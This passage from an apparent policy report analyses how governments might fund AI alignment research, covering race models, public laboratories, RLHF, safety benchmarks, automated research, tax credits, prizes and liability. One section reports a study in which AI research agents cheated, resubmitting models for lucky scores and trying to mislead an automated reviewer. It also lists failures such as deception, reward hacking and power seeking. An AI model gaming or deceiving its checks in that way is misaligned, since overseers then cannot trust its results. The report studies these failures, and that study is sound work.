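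A developer can also be cautious in the sense that it would lose more from a disaster. Suppose two developers differ only in this way. Helping the cautious one leads its careless rival to drop precautions to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to compensate for the lost safety. Helping the careless one eases the pressure on it, and its cautious rival won't give up much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues therefore find that helping the less cautious developer is better for many combinations of parameter values.

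I don't expect a real government to apply these rules, because it would need to know θ, how productive and cautious each developer is, and who could cause a disaster.

A company's public statements about safety are weak evidence about any of this. The model is more useful as a warning that subsidizing the developer that seems most responsible can make its rivals less careful.

The evidence for these claims is limited. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many chosen combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them, which is weaker than a mathematical proof. Most of their cases have two developers, and each knows everything about the other. Developers also can't enter or leave the race, though a large subsidy to one might drive others out or attract newcomers who hope for the next subsidy. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that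 entry matters: firms may release AI too early because they want the advantage of being first, or hold back too long to learn from their rivals' experience.

### A public laboratory that competes

A government could build frontier AI itself instead of choosing a company to support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can raise welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that puts safety before speed could be a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

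The simplified race can separate these two benefits. Suppose two private firms have 4 units of resources each, and the government adds a laboratory with 4 units that spends only a tenth of them on speed, so its own risk of causing a catastrophe is 10%. The overall risk falls from 28.3% to 26.4% because the laboratory sometimes wins, even though the private firms become slightly less careful and their risk rises from 28.3% to 29.2%. With eight private firms of 1 unit each, the overall risk falls from 35.8% to 32.5%, and the private firms become more careful by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the benefit in this illustration comes from the laboratory's chance of winning, so a laboratory too slow to ever win would achieve very little.

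If impatient officials in the two-firm example moved half of the government laboratory's resources into speed, the overall risk would rise to 41%. The government would have added a third competitor more reckless than the other two. That could happen if ministers wanted a success before an election or feared that another country was about to win.

Who can cause a disaster also matters. If developers that lose the race can cause one, adding a public laboratory that is 95% safe multiplies the chance of avoiding disaster by 0.95, unless its presence makes the others safer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, helping a cautious competitor often makes the others less safe. But all the developers in that model want to win, and Jensen and colleagues point out that their warning doesn't apply to a developer that cares only about safety. Whether a public laboratory is such a developer depends on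 what its staff and ministers would do if it fell behind.

Another difficulty, suggested by the work of Fudenberg and Koh, is that a public laboratory could not hold back a private leader on its own by refusing to go past a dangerous point. When one firm stops, the danger continues as long as the other keeps advancing. The laboratory could even encourage the leader to advance, since in their model a stronger rival gives a firm at least as much reason to keep improving its own technology as a weaker one does.

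A public body can do alignment research without competing on capability. AISI does not try to build the most capable AI, so its effect on the race is much closer to a university's than to an AI developer's.

### Researchers outside the race

Neither model includes universities or non-profits, but both can show what happens when their results reach developers. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a better safety method that everybody can use raises *A*, the productivity of safety work, for every developer. In the earlier example of two developers with θ = 1.5 that are each 90% safe, outside research that doubles *A* would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 81% to about 90% if neither developer changed its behaviour. In the new equilibrium the chance rises to about 85%, so the offset share is about half. Halving the price of compute for the same two developers lowered the chance to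 80%. The research helps here, unlike cheaper compute, because it makes only safety work more productive.

That advantage can disappear if the research also improves performance. In the same example, a result that doubles *A* leaves safety no better if it also raises *B*, the productivity of performance research, by about 59%. A larger increase in *B* makes a disaster more likely.

In the race modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a small programme of support can raise the risk. Suppose that outsiders' safety work is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. A firm that receives one free unit of safety work can then move one unit of its own resources from safety to speed, exactly as if it had received a unit of money. In the simplified version with eight firms of 1 unit each, giving every firm one free unit of safety work raises the risk from 35.8% to 36.2%. With two firms of that size,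 it lowers the risk from 30.9% to 29.7%.

But firms eventually run out of people to move from safety to speed, and then they can't respond to further safety work by outsiders. With eight firms, the risk peaks at 36.4%, when outsiders supply 1.75 units of safety work per firm. It falls to 25% at 3 units per firm and 10% at 9. As with the performance ceiling, a large programme can reduce the risk even if the first grants do not.

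A real developer could not hand all its safety work to a university. It needs its own staff to install a new method, test it on unreleased systems and notice when it stops working, which limits how many people it can move to capability work. Outside research is also limited, because a university team that cannot test its method on the latest systems may produce one that works only on older ones. A government can help by arranging access for outside researchers. This costs less than a compute subsidy and gives the developer little it could use to compete on capability.

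Universities and non-profits are the safest recipients to begin with. A grant to them doesn't directly change which developer is ahead, and the evidence on research subsidies suggests that it is more likely than a grant to a developer to pay for work that would not otherwise happen. The case for paying a developer is strongest when the work needs something only the developer has, such as access to an unreleased system, and the government can check that the money is spent on safety.

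## Deciding which research to fund

A grant to a university favours no developer directly, but the research can still make every developer's systems more capable. For example, a method that makes an AI system follow its user's instructions more closely reduces the risk of unwanted harm. It also makes the system a better product, and the extra sales can pay for more computing power. A funder therefore has to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability.

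### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known alignment method with both effects is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a system's answers, for example by choosing the better of two. A second AI model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the system to give answers that the second model rates highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) calls RLHF the central method for adapting the most advanced language models after their initial training.

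Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could tackle harder problems, such as complicated plans whose consequences people often cannot judge, and systems that may behave well in training but badly afterwards. Some proposals for solving these problems, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, build directly on RLHF. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper flaws. A working version also let researchers study real failures instead of arguing about hypothetical ones.

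Christiano thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that training a system to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other companies would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also doubted that holding such work back would help much, because investment may jump later if people underestimate AI for longer, and because he expected most useful safety research to happen once systems are close to being dangerous.

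A critic in the comments disagreed, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model. He said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which he considered equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. He didn't think this was inevitable, because the only other capability-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF was Anthropic, which shared many of the same people.

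Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anybody could easily try. He thought the public would have noticed how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that crediting this much investment to each decision of similar importance would add up to far more than all the money in AI. One participant in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the disputed $10 billion 2 to 5% of the total.

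The dispute depends on how soon somebody else would have built RLHF and how much of ChatGPT's success came from it. Neither side had a measurement that could settle these questions. A public funder faces an easier decision now. Developers already have a commercial reason to pay for better RLHF, so a grant for it would probably add little.

Christiano did not consider all RLHF research useful for alignment. He favoured work on rare but very costly failures, on tasks where people cannot easily judge the answer, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. He also wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of the dangerous behaviour they fear. Customers are less likely to notice progress on these topics, so they are better candidates for public money.

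### Whether safety scores measure safety

Applicants for alignment grants often promise to improve a system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because AI models become more capable.

They first used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models, to turn the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks into one capability score for each model. This score captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

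| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
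| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the correlation between capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, so several safety tests correlated with general capability at least as strongly as capability tests correlate with each other on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were open to "safetywashing", or presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They warned that researchers might do this to win grants.

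The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives an answer with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for answering more questions correctly. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20% correlation with accuracy.

These correlations describe differences between models and don't measure the effect of a research project. Companies with large training budgets may also do more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score can be a fair measure when researchers compare two methods on the same model. A funder should therefore ask applicants to test the same model with and without the new method, on both safety and capability.

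Later studies partly support *Safetywashing*. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It found that some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to each other. On one widely reported bias test, for example, a model can lose points for poor reasoning as well as for prejudice. But benchmarks for the same safety concept also often ranked models differently, so a model that ranks high on one test of refusing harmful requests may rank low on another. Desai and colleagues caution that this may happen because safety has many parts, not because the tests are bad.

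Results from tests of behaviour are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models tend to make dangerous choices, found a correlation of only about 10% between general capability and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with better scores on two knowledge tests did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). The negative correlation weakened to −16% when they added more models, and they treat all their results as exploratory. They also found that a program that labels everything "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models on the main score of one safety benchmark.

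Low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledged. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed their data and found that many of the low-correlation benchmarks also correlated weakly with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. A funder should ask which failure a project would reduce, and not settle for a higher average "safety score".

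### Getting safety methods first

Jonas Sandbrink and his co-authors argued more broadly in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) that governments and funders should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, bringing forward those that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it.

Suppose that AI able to run a company without supervision will arrive in five years, and a reliable way to monitor it will arrive in six. For a year, society would have such AI without a reliable way to monitor it. A project that brings monitoring forward by two years and the AI by six months removes that gap, even though it speeds up capability. If a project brings both forward by one year, the gap remains and everyone has less time to prepare.

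The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict these effects. People who knew the history of RLHF well still disagreed greatly about its effect on the pace of AI. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks would track capability. Tests with deliberately difficult text and tests with jailbreaks both measure resistance to an adversary, but one of the text tests had an 82% correlation with capability, while the jailbreak tests correlated negatively with it.

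A funder can choose better than at random without exact predictions. It can also start with small grants and measure their effects on both alignment and capability before paying for more. This works best for methods that are nearly ready to use. By then, however, other researchers may know enough to finish the work without the grant, so ending the funding may not prevent the gain in capability.

### A screening rule

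The safety formula in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* provides a rough way to compare projects. Suppose a project raises the odds of a safe outcome by *a*% at a given level of performance, and also raises performance by *b*%. The overall change in the odds, in percent, is roughly

*a* − θ*b*

where θ, as before, is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 4, the odds improve by about 4% when θ is 1.5 and worsen by about 2% when θ is 3. For a system that starts at 90% safe, this means a change to about 90.3% or 89.8%.

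Nobody knows θ for frontier AI, but the funder can calculate the value at which a project stops helping by dividing *a* by *b*, which gives 2.5 here. Reviewers who cannot agree on θ may still agree that it is probably below 2.5, or that a project that stops helping when θ exceeds 0.5 is too risky.

The rule applies to small changes and assumes that developers keep using the same amounts of computing power for safety and performance. If a result improves every developer's performance equally, no developer's chance of winning changes, so in this model the project has the same effect as a pure safety improvement of *a* − θ*b*. Developers' reactions can then cancel part of the gain, about half in the earlier two-developer example. Both *a* and *b* should include only changes that would not have happened without the grant. If a company would have published the same method six months later, the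 grant changes safety and performance for only six months.

The next table applies the rule to three types of project, with invented figures.

| Project | *a* | *b* | Change in odds if θ = 1.5 | Change in odds if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 10 | 4 | +4% | −2% |
| Test for dangerous behaviour, developer acts on every warning | 12 | 0 | +12% | +12% |
| The same test, developer acts on half the warnings | 6 | 0 | +6% | +6% |
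| The same test, developer ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Theory with a 1 in 20 chance of a major new method | 100 if it succeeds | 10 if it succeeds | +4% on average | +3% on average |

Training methods are the most likely to improve performance as well as safety, so the funder should insist on measuring both. Modeling Cooperation points out that a method that works only at modest levels of performance has one advantage, which is that developers cannot trade its benefits for more capability.

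*Tests for dangerous behaviour.* A test reduces risk only when somebody uses the result to repair the system, delay its release or restrict what it can do. In the table, 10% of systems are dangerous and the new test catches a tenth of those, so acting on every warning lowers the share to 9%. A test can do harm if a developer takes a pass as proof of safety and drops other precautions. Before paying for a test, the funder should ask who will see the result and what they will do if the system fails the test.

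Theoretical research, such as a mathematical result about when a system can be trusted, may have no use for years, so its benefits and side effects are hard to estimate. In the table, a successful project would double the safety odds and raise performance by 10%, but 19 projects in 20 achieve nothing. The average gain is still similar to that of the training method at the lower θ and better at the higher one. Because most projects fail and a success could come too late, a government would need to fund many at once. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to the Alignment Project, covers the whole range from theoretical to empirical questions.

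### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which changes both what it costs and which parts of it need people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley published in August, gave this work to agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small AI models:

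| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
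| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing the job |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general capability. They also kept one benchmark hidden for each failure, to check that the agents had not just learned to pass the tests they could see. Training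 with the agents' top method improved the model's score on all ten hidden benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

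The conditions favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not present the study as a direct comparison. The humans had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Experts at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources. The study is stronger evidence that AI can cheaply search many possible solutions than that it has better research ideas.

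The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve their methods.

A funder concerned about capability would need an extra check, because Chen and colleagues tested for *losses* of capability and the screening rule also requires an estimate of any gain. Someone could probably use the same setup to search for ways to make AI more capable by replacing the safety benchmarks with capability ones. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some serious failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, and each experiment would then take much longer.

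### Why theory may still need people

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automating research that has no reliable score could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. This could happen even if the AI doing the research is not trying to deceive anyone.

Nobody can safely test a very powerful system by releasing it to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the real system. People often judge this badly. AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will be harder to find. Its reasoning may also become too complicated for people to follow.

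Evidence from several safety checks is also hard to combine, because the checks may share the same errors. Suppose five checks would each miss a dangerous system half the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it in only one case in 32. If the same AI designed all five and gave them the same blind spot, they could all miss it half the time. An automated laboratory could therefore produce a large amount of evidence that is little more informative than one experiment.

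Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work of this kind, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Automation looks promising where a good test already exists, but it remains much harder to decide what to test and whether to trust the test.

This helps explain why Resolution, whose co-founder Geoffrey Irving also co-wrote the AISI paper, wants to combine theory with automation. Theory might help researchers break a judgement that people cannot check into smaller steps that they can, or predict when good behaviour on easy tasks will carry over to difficult ones. AI agents could then do more of the work. Bowkis and colleagues describe both approaches as open problems, so Resolution's large grant is a bet that researchers can solve enough of these problems in time.

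### Computing power or salaries

Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, compared with $1,200 for a person who uses the full eight hours. The $4 excludes the chips used to train and test the models, and neither figure includes building the benchmarks. Even so, the difference is large enough for a public funder to consider buying computing power instead of paying more salaries.

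Buying computing power has another advantage. When salary funding rises suddenly, much of the increase can go to higher pay for existing researchers, as in the hypothetical field described earlier. A £20 million fund would hardly affect the worldwide price of computing power, so more of its money would pay for additional experiments.

Cheap experiments are useful only if somebody can check the results. Suppose an AI agent can produce a new method for £20, and checking it properly takes £1,000 worth of a researcher's time. With £100,000, the fund gets 98 checked methods. Free agents would raise that to only 100, while better tools that halved the cost of checking would raise it to 192. Here, paying people to develop better tests and tools is far more useful than buying cheaper agents.

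Developers also have reason to pay for automated work on jailbreaks and hallucinations, since these failures embarrass them and annoy their customers. Publicly funded computing power is more likely to produce research that wouldn't otherwise be done if it goes to problems developers neglect or to independent checks of their claims.

A sensible grant would pay first for the people who design the tests and check the results, then for as much computing power as they can use well. The funder should let teams move money between the two during the grant, because a division that makes sense in 2026 could be out of date a year later. The funder should also keep some of its tests secret, so that neither human applicants nor AI agents can train a model to pass them.

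## Choosing between grants, tax credits, prizes and penalties

To get alignment research done, a government can award grants, hire researchers itself, cut taxes for developers that do safety work, offer a prize for a particular result, or penalise developers that neglect safety. The right choice depends on whether nobody knows how to make a system safe, developers know how but don't use the method, or competition pushes them to take risks regardless of what they know.

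### Grants and state institutes

With a grant, researchers propose the work, the funder chooses among the proposals, and the state pays whether or not the research succeeds. This suits questions whose answers nobody can describe in advance, such as how to supervise a system that is better at its task than its supervisor is. Applying for grants costs money. If each of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project took two weeks of work at £2,000 a week (invented figures), applicants spent £3.2 million competing for £27 million. Grants also fail when the funder picks projects that a developer would have paid for, or projects so certain to succeed that researchers learn little from them.

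A government that runs its own institute, as Britain does with AISI, sets the research agenda. It can move people to a new problem within days and keep them on it for years. It can also check developers' claims without depending on developers for income. But the state must pay salaries every year, and one bad decision by the director can misdirect the whole programme, whereas 60 grants spread the risk. The institute also loses knowledge when people leave, as AISI did when some staff founded Resolution.

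### A tax credit for safety research

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a percentage of what it spends on qualifying research. The company chooses the research, so officials don't have to judge which ideas are promising. The state cannot fix the cost in advance, because every company that qualifies can claim. Universities and non-profits that pay no corporate tax get nothing from an ordinary credit, although they are the safest recipients.

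In *Racing to Safety* (*SMU Law Review*, 2026), law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make a detailed proposal for US tax incentives for AI safety research. They claim that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. Companies keep the rewards of powerful AI, while society bears the worst risks. Rules that would make the companies bear those risks are largely unavailable, because American policymakers think such rules would hold back only American firms. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

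Their proposal combines a credit for safety research, an incentive for consumers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), an earlier draft by Arbel and Eyal-Cohen, adds some detail, according to a machine-generated summary on Arbel's website.

The research credit would cover work such as testing and alignment. The draft also suggests letting companies deduct safety research on better terms than research that only increases capability. This would make safety research cheaper relative to capability research, which a general research subsidy does not do.

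Suppose a 20% tax credit persuades developers to raise their safety spending from $500 million to $550 million. The government pays 20% of the whole $550 million, or $110 million, to get $50 million of new work, which is $2.20 per new dollar. This is still cheaper than the grant programme in the earlier example, where each new pound cost £3 because only a third of the research was additional.

If developers spent $550 million, a 20 percent credit on only the spending above $500 million would cost $10 million, or 20 cents per dollar of new work. But to set that threshold, the government would have to know what developers would have spent without the credit. If they would have spent $540 million anyway, the same $10 million buys only $10 million of new work.

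A rival proposal uses the previous year's spending as the baseline. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a 25% credit for developers that increase their spending on AI security research and publish the results, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) would also require developers to publish a policy on matters such as risk assessment and human oversight, and would end the credit after ten years.

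That baseline could reward companies for moving their spending between years. If the credit applies to all spending in a qualifying year, a developer that spends $500 million every year gets nothing, while one that alternates between $450 million and $550 million does the same amount of research and collects $137.5 million every second year.

The consumer incentive in the 2025 draft is an "AI Reliability Credit" for people who buy certified products, modelled on tax incentives for energy efficiency. Developers could adopt known safety methods to avoid losing customers to certified products. But nothing measures alignment the way a meter measures a refrigerator's electricity use. The draft's certificates would cover matters such as bias and data protection, so a certified system could still be dangerous in other ways. The credit would also increase spending on AI. If 10 million people each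 paid $240 a year for certified products and got 10% back, the government would spend $240 million a year, much of it on people who would have bought the same product anyway.

Under the recapture rule, an unsafe developer would have to repay its tax benefits, and the government would spend the money on public safety projects. A developer that has collected $110 million a year for three years risks losing $330 million. If it thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, its expected loss is only $33 million, which the gains from an early release could easily exceed. A careless developer that never claimed the safety credit would have nothing to repay unless the rule also covered its other tax benefits. The draft also includes tax surcharges for systems that endanger the public.

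### Relabelling ordinary work as safety research

A tax credit for safety research rewards a company for relabelling other spending as safety research, as well as for doing more of it. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured this problem in ordinary research. China gave large tax cuts to companies that spent more than a set share of their sales on research. Some companies reached the threshold partly by recording administrative costs as research, according to a 2017 account of the study by Chen, Liu and colleagues. Using a model fitted to tax records, the economists estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending.

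In the 20% credit example, if half of the $50 million increase were relabelled work, the cost per new dollar of research would double to $4.40. If all of it were relabelled work, the government would pay $110 million and get no new research.

Relabelling could be easier in AI than in Chinese manufacturing, because the same training can make a system safer and more useful. Take the earlier developer with 20 people studying deception and 200 training its products to follow instructions. If each person costs $1 million a year, including computing power, a 20% credit is worth $4 million if it covers only the smaller group and $44 million if it covers both. Without lying, the developer can gain $40 million by using the wider definition.

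The draft proposal would have the US Internal Revenue Service demand detailed records and use the industry's own benchmarks to identify real safety work. Those benchmarks are a weak defence, given that Ren and colleagues found about half of the safety benchmarks they studied open to safetywashing. A narrower credit would be harder to abuse. For example, it could cover only payments to independent testers and universities, where an invoice shows who did the work.

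In simulations by Chen, Liu and colleagues, tax cuts with a threshold, like China's, worked better than ordinary credits when relabelling was common. One likely reason is that a company past the threshold gains nothing by relabelling more, whereas a credit pays for every extra dollar. But a threshold is hard to set when there are only a few frontier developers, because they will all already meet one that is too low and none will try to meet one that is too high.

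### Tax relief that also pays for capability

American tax law already subsidises AI research, whatever its purpose. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, an anonymous guide that cites the statutes. Congress has made immediate deduction permanent again, as Bloomberg Law's *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn’t a Victory, It’s a Reset* describes. Companies can also claim a credit of up to 20% of qualifying research spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method. The guide lists engineers' wages and cloud computing among the costs that can qualify.

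Research qualifies for the credit only if it aims to improve a product's function, performance, reliability or quality, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape*. Alignment research can pass this test, but so can work that only makes a system more capable, so the law barely changes their relative cost. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, making computing power cheaper for every developer lowers safety if safety gets much harder to achieve as performance rises. A new safety credit would have to counteract any harm done by the general tax relief.

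OpenAI wants the credit rules updated for modern computing. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* agrees, arguing that reserving capacity in someone else's data centre is different from owning the equipment. The change may be sensible tax policy, but it would make capability research cheaper along with safety research. To favour safety, a government could limit the new relief to computing power for safety experiments, though it would face the relabelling problem again.

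### Prizes and purchase commitments

With a prize, the state describes a result and pays whoever achieves it first. Competitors choose their own methods and bear the cost of failure. A government might offer £10 million for a test that finds hidden goals that independent researchers have trained into a set of AI models.

The state pays a prize only for success, but the prize has to be large enough to make up for each team's risk of losing. If a £10 million prize is certain to be won and each attempt costs £2 million, about five equally good teams will enter, because a sixth would push each team's expected winnings below its costs. Together, the five teams will spend as much as the prize is worth. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone succeeds, at most two teams will enter. A small university group may be unable to enter at all, because it needs money before it has a result.

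Defining the result that should win the prize is harder. A team could win with a test that finds planted goals but misses the ones that arise naturally. Secret test cases would help, but judges can't reward an answer they don't know how to recognise. Prizes therefore suit the well-defined failures that automated researchers already handle well.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if it meets a stated standard. A government could promise to spend £100 million a year on AI services that pass independent safety tests. If it needs such services anyway and pays 5% extra for safe ones, the added cost is about £5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* favours incentives of this general kind over mandates and cites Volvo, which built its reputation on car safety while its rivals competed on horsepower and design.

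Unlike a research grant, a purchase commitment gives developers a reason to put a known method into their products. But a £100 million commitment is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with £50 billion in annual sales, so it may not justify much delay. The developer could also make a safer version for the government and sell a riskier one to everybody else. The commitment should therefore require the method in every product the company sells.

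### Rewarding safety or punishing its neglect

Fines and audits let developers choose how to comply and cost the state little beyond inspectors and courts. They can fail by missing violations or by slowing work that was never very dangerous. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compared rewards and punishments in a model of a technology race.

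Developers in the model always work either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and is slower. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may have a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on the probability of disaster:

- Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive.
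- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone worked safely, but competition leads them to work unsafely.
- Below 33%, unsafe work is better for the developers as a group, because the extra speed is worth the risk.

At 50%, for example, two unsafe developers each earn 75% as much per unit of time as they would if both were safe. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one expects 150% as much, because it wins the whole prize instead of half.

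Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. In the middle range, punishment usually reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did, and it worked even when the punisher lost as much speed as the offender. Rewards did better only when they were large and the recipient gained much more speed than the giver lost. In the low-risk range, though, effective punishment discouraged unsafe work that the group would have been better off allowing, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how high the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high.

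The model's weakest assumption for alignment is that only the risk-taker suffers from a disaster. If the public suffers too, unsafe work that looks worthwhile to developers may do society far more harm than good, and the case for punishment is stronger. The model also has competitors, rather than a government, provide the incentives. Developers that fund rewards always do worse than safe developers that only receive them, so rewards are rare in the model. That is a reason for a government to provide them.

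### When business customers pay for safety

A developer may also invest in safety because its customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing companies, such as travel agencies using a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, so the provider can charge the agency more for a safer chatbot. The agencies can also do extra safety training with their own data.

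The provider may invest too little because bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit. By Tsoy's formulas, a provider that sells subscriptions and gets half of the gain from each deal may do only a quarter as much safety training as would be best for the industry. (This illustration assumes that the agencies also do some training and that the provider's data carries over only moderately well to their work.)

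In this model, as long as the agencies do some of the training, doubling the cost of an accident through fines has the same effect on total safety as halving the price of the agencies' training through subsidies. If accidents fall in proportion to the training data, either measure cuts them by about 29%. But fines reduce the companies' profits and could slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise profits at the taxpayer's expense.

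It also matters who receives the subsidy. If the agencies already do some training, a subsidy to the provider makes the agencies do less, and total safety doesn't change until they have stopped altogether. This is the crowding out described earlier, except that business customers, rather than a developer, cut back their own work. A subsidy to the agencies raises total safety straight away.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which limits how well the model applies to the most serious alignment failures. A travel agency will pay to avoid angry customers, but not much to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and a single provider. It is best read as an argument against spending public money on everyday errors that businesses already have reason to fix.

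### Liability and money posted in advance

Liability makes a developer pay for damage it causes. In the two-developer contest described earlier, raising the developers' own losses from a disaster reduced the risk far more than research did. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the "suicide region", explains why liability could matter so much in a race.

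Suppose releasing a powerful AI costs a developer 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two developers 100. The first to release a safe AI gets the whole prize. A developer that waits loses the prize and still suffers if its rival causes a disaster. Because the danger is the same either way, it doesn't affect the decision, and the developer releases if the prize exceeds 12.5. Release would be worthwhile only above 37.5 if the developer counted its own expected losses from a disaster, and only above 62.5 if it counted both developers' losses.

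If the developer that releases the AI must also pay a penalty of 50 after a disaster, it will wait until the prize exceeds 25. Raising the threshold to 62.5 would require a penalty of 200, twice the damage to each developer. Giving the loser 40% of the prize would also raise the threshold to 62.5, without any penalty.

No court could collect the penalty after a catastrophe that destroyed society, so Tan wants developers to hand over the money before release. An independent custodian would hold it, and a developer that released its AI without a safety certificate would lose the money even if nothing went wrong. The formula doesn't match this rule, because it has the developer pay only after a disaster. If an uncertified developer were sure to lose the money, a penalty of 40 would be enough in the example, instead of 200.

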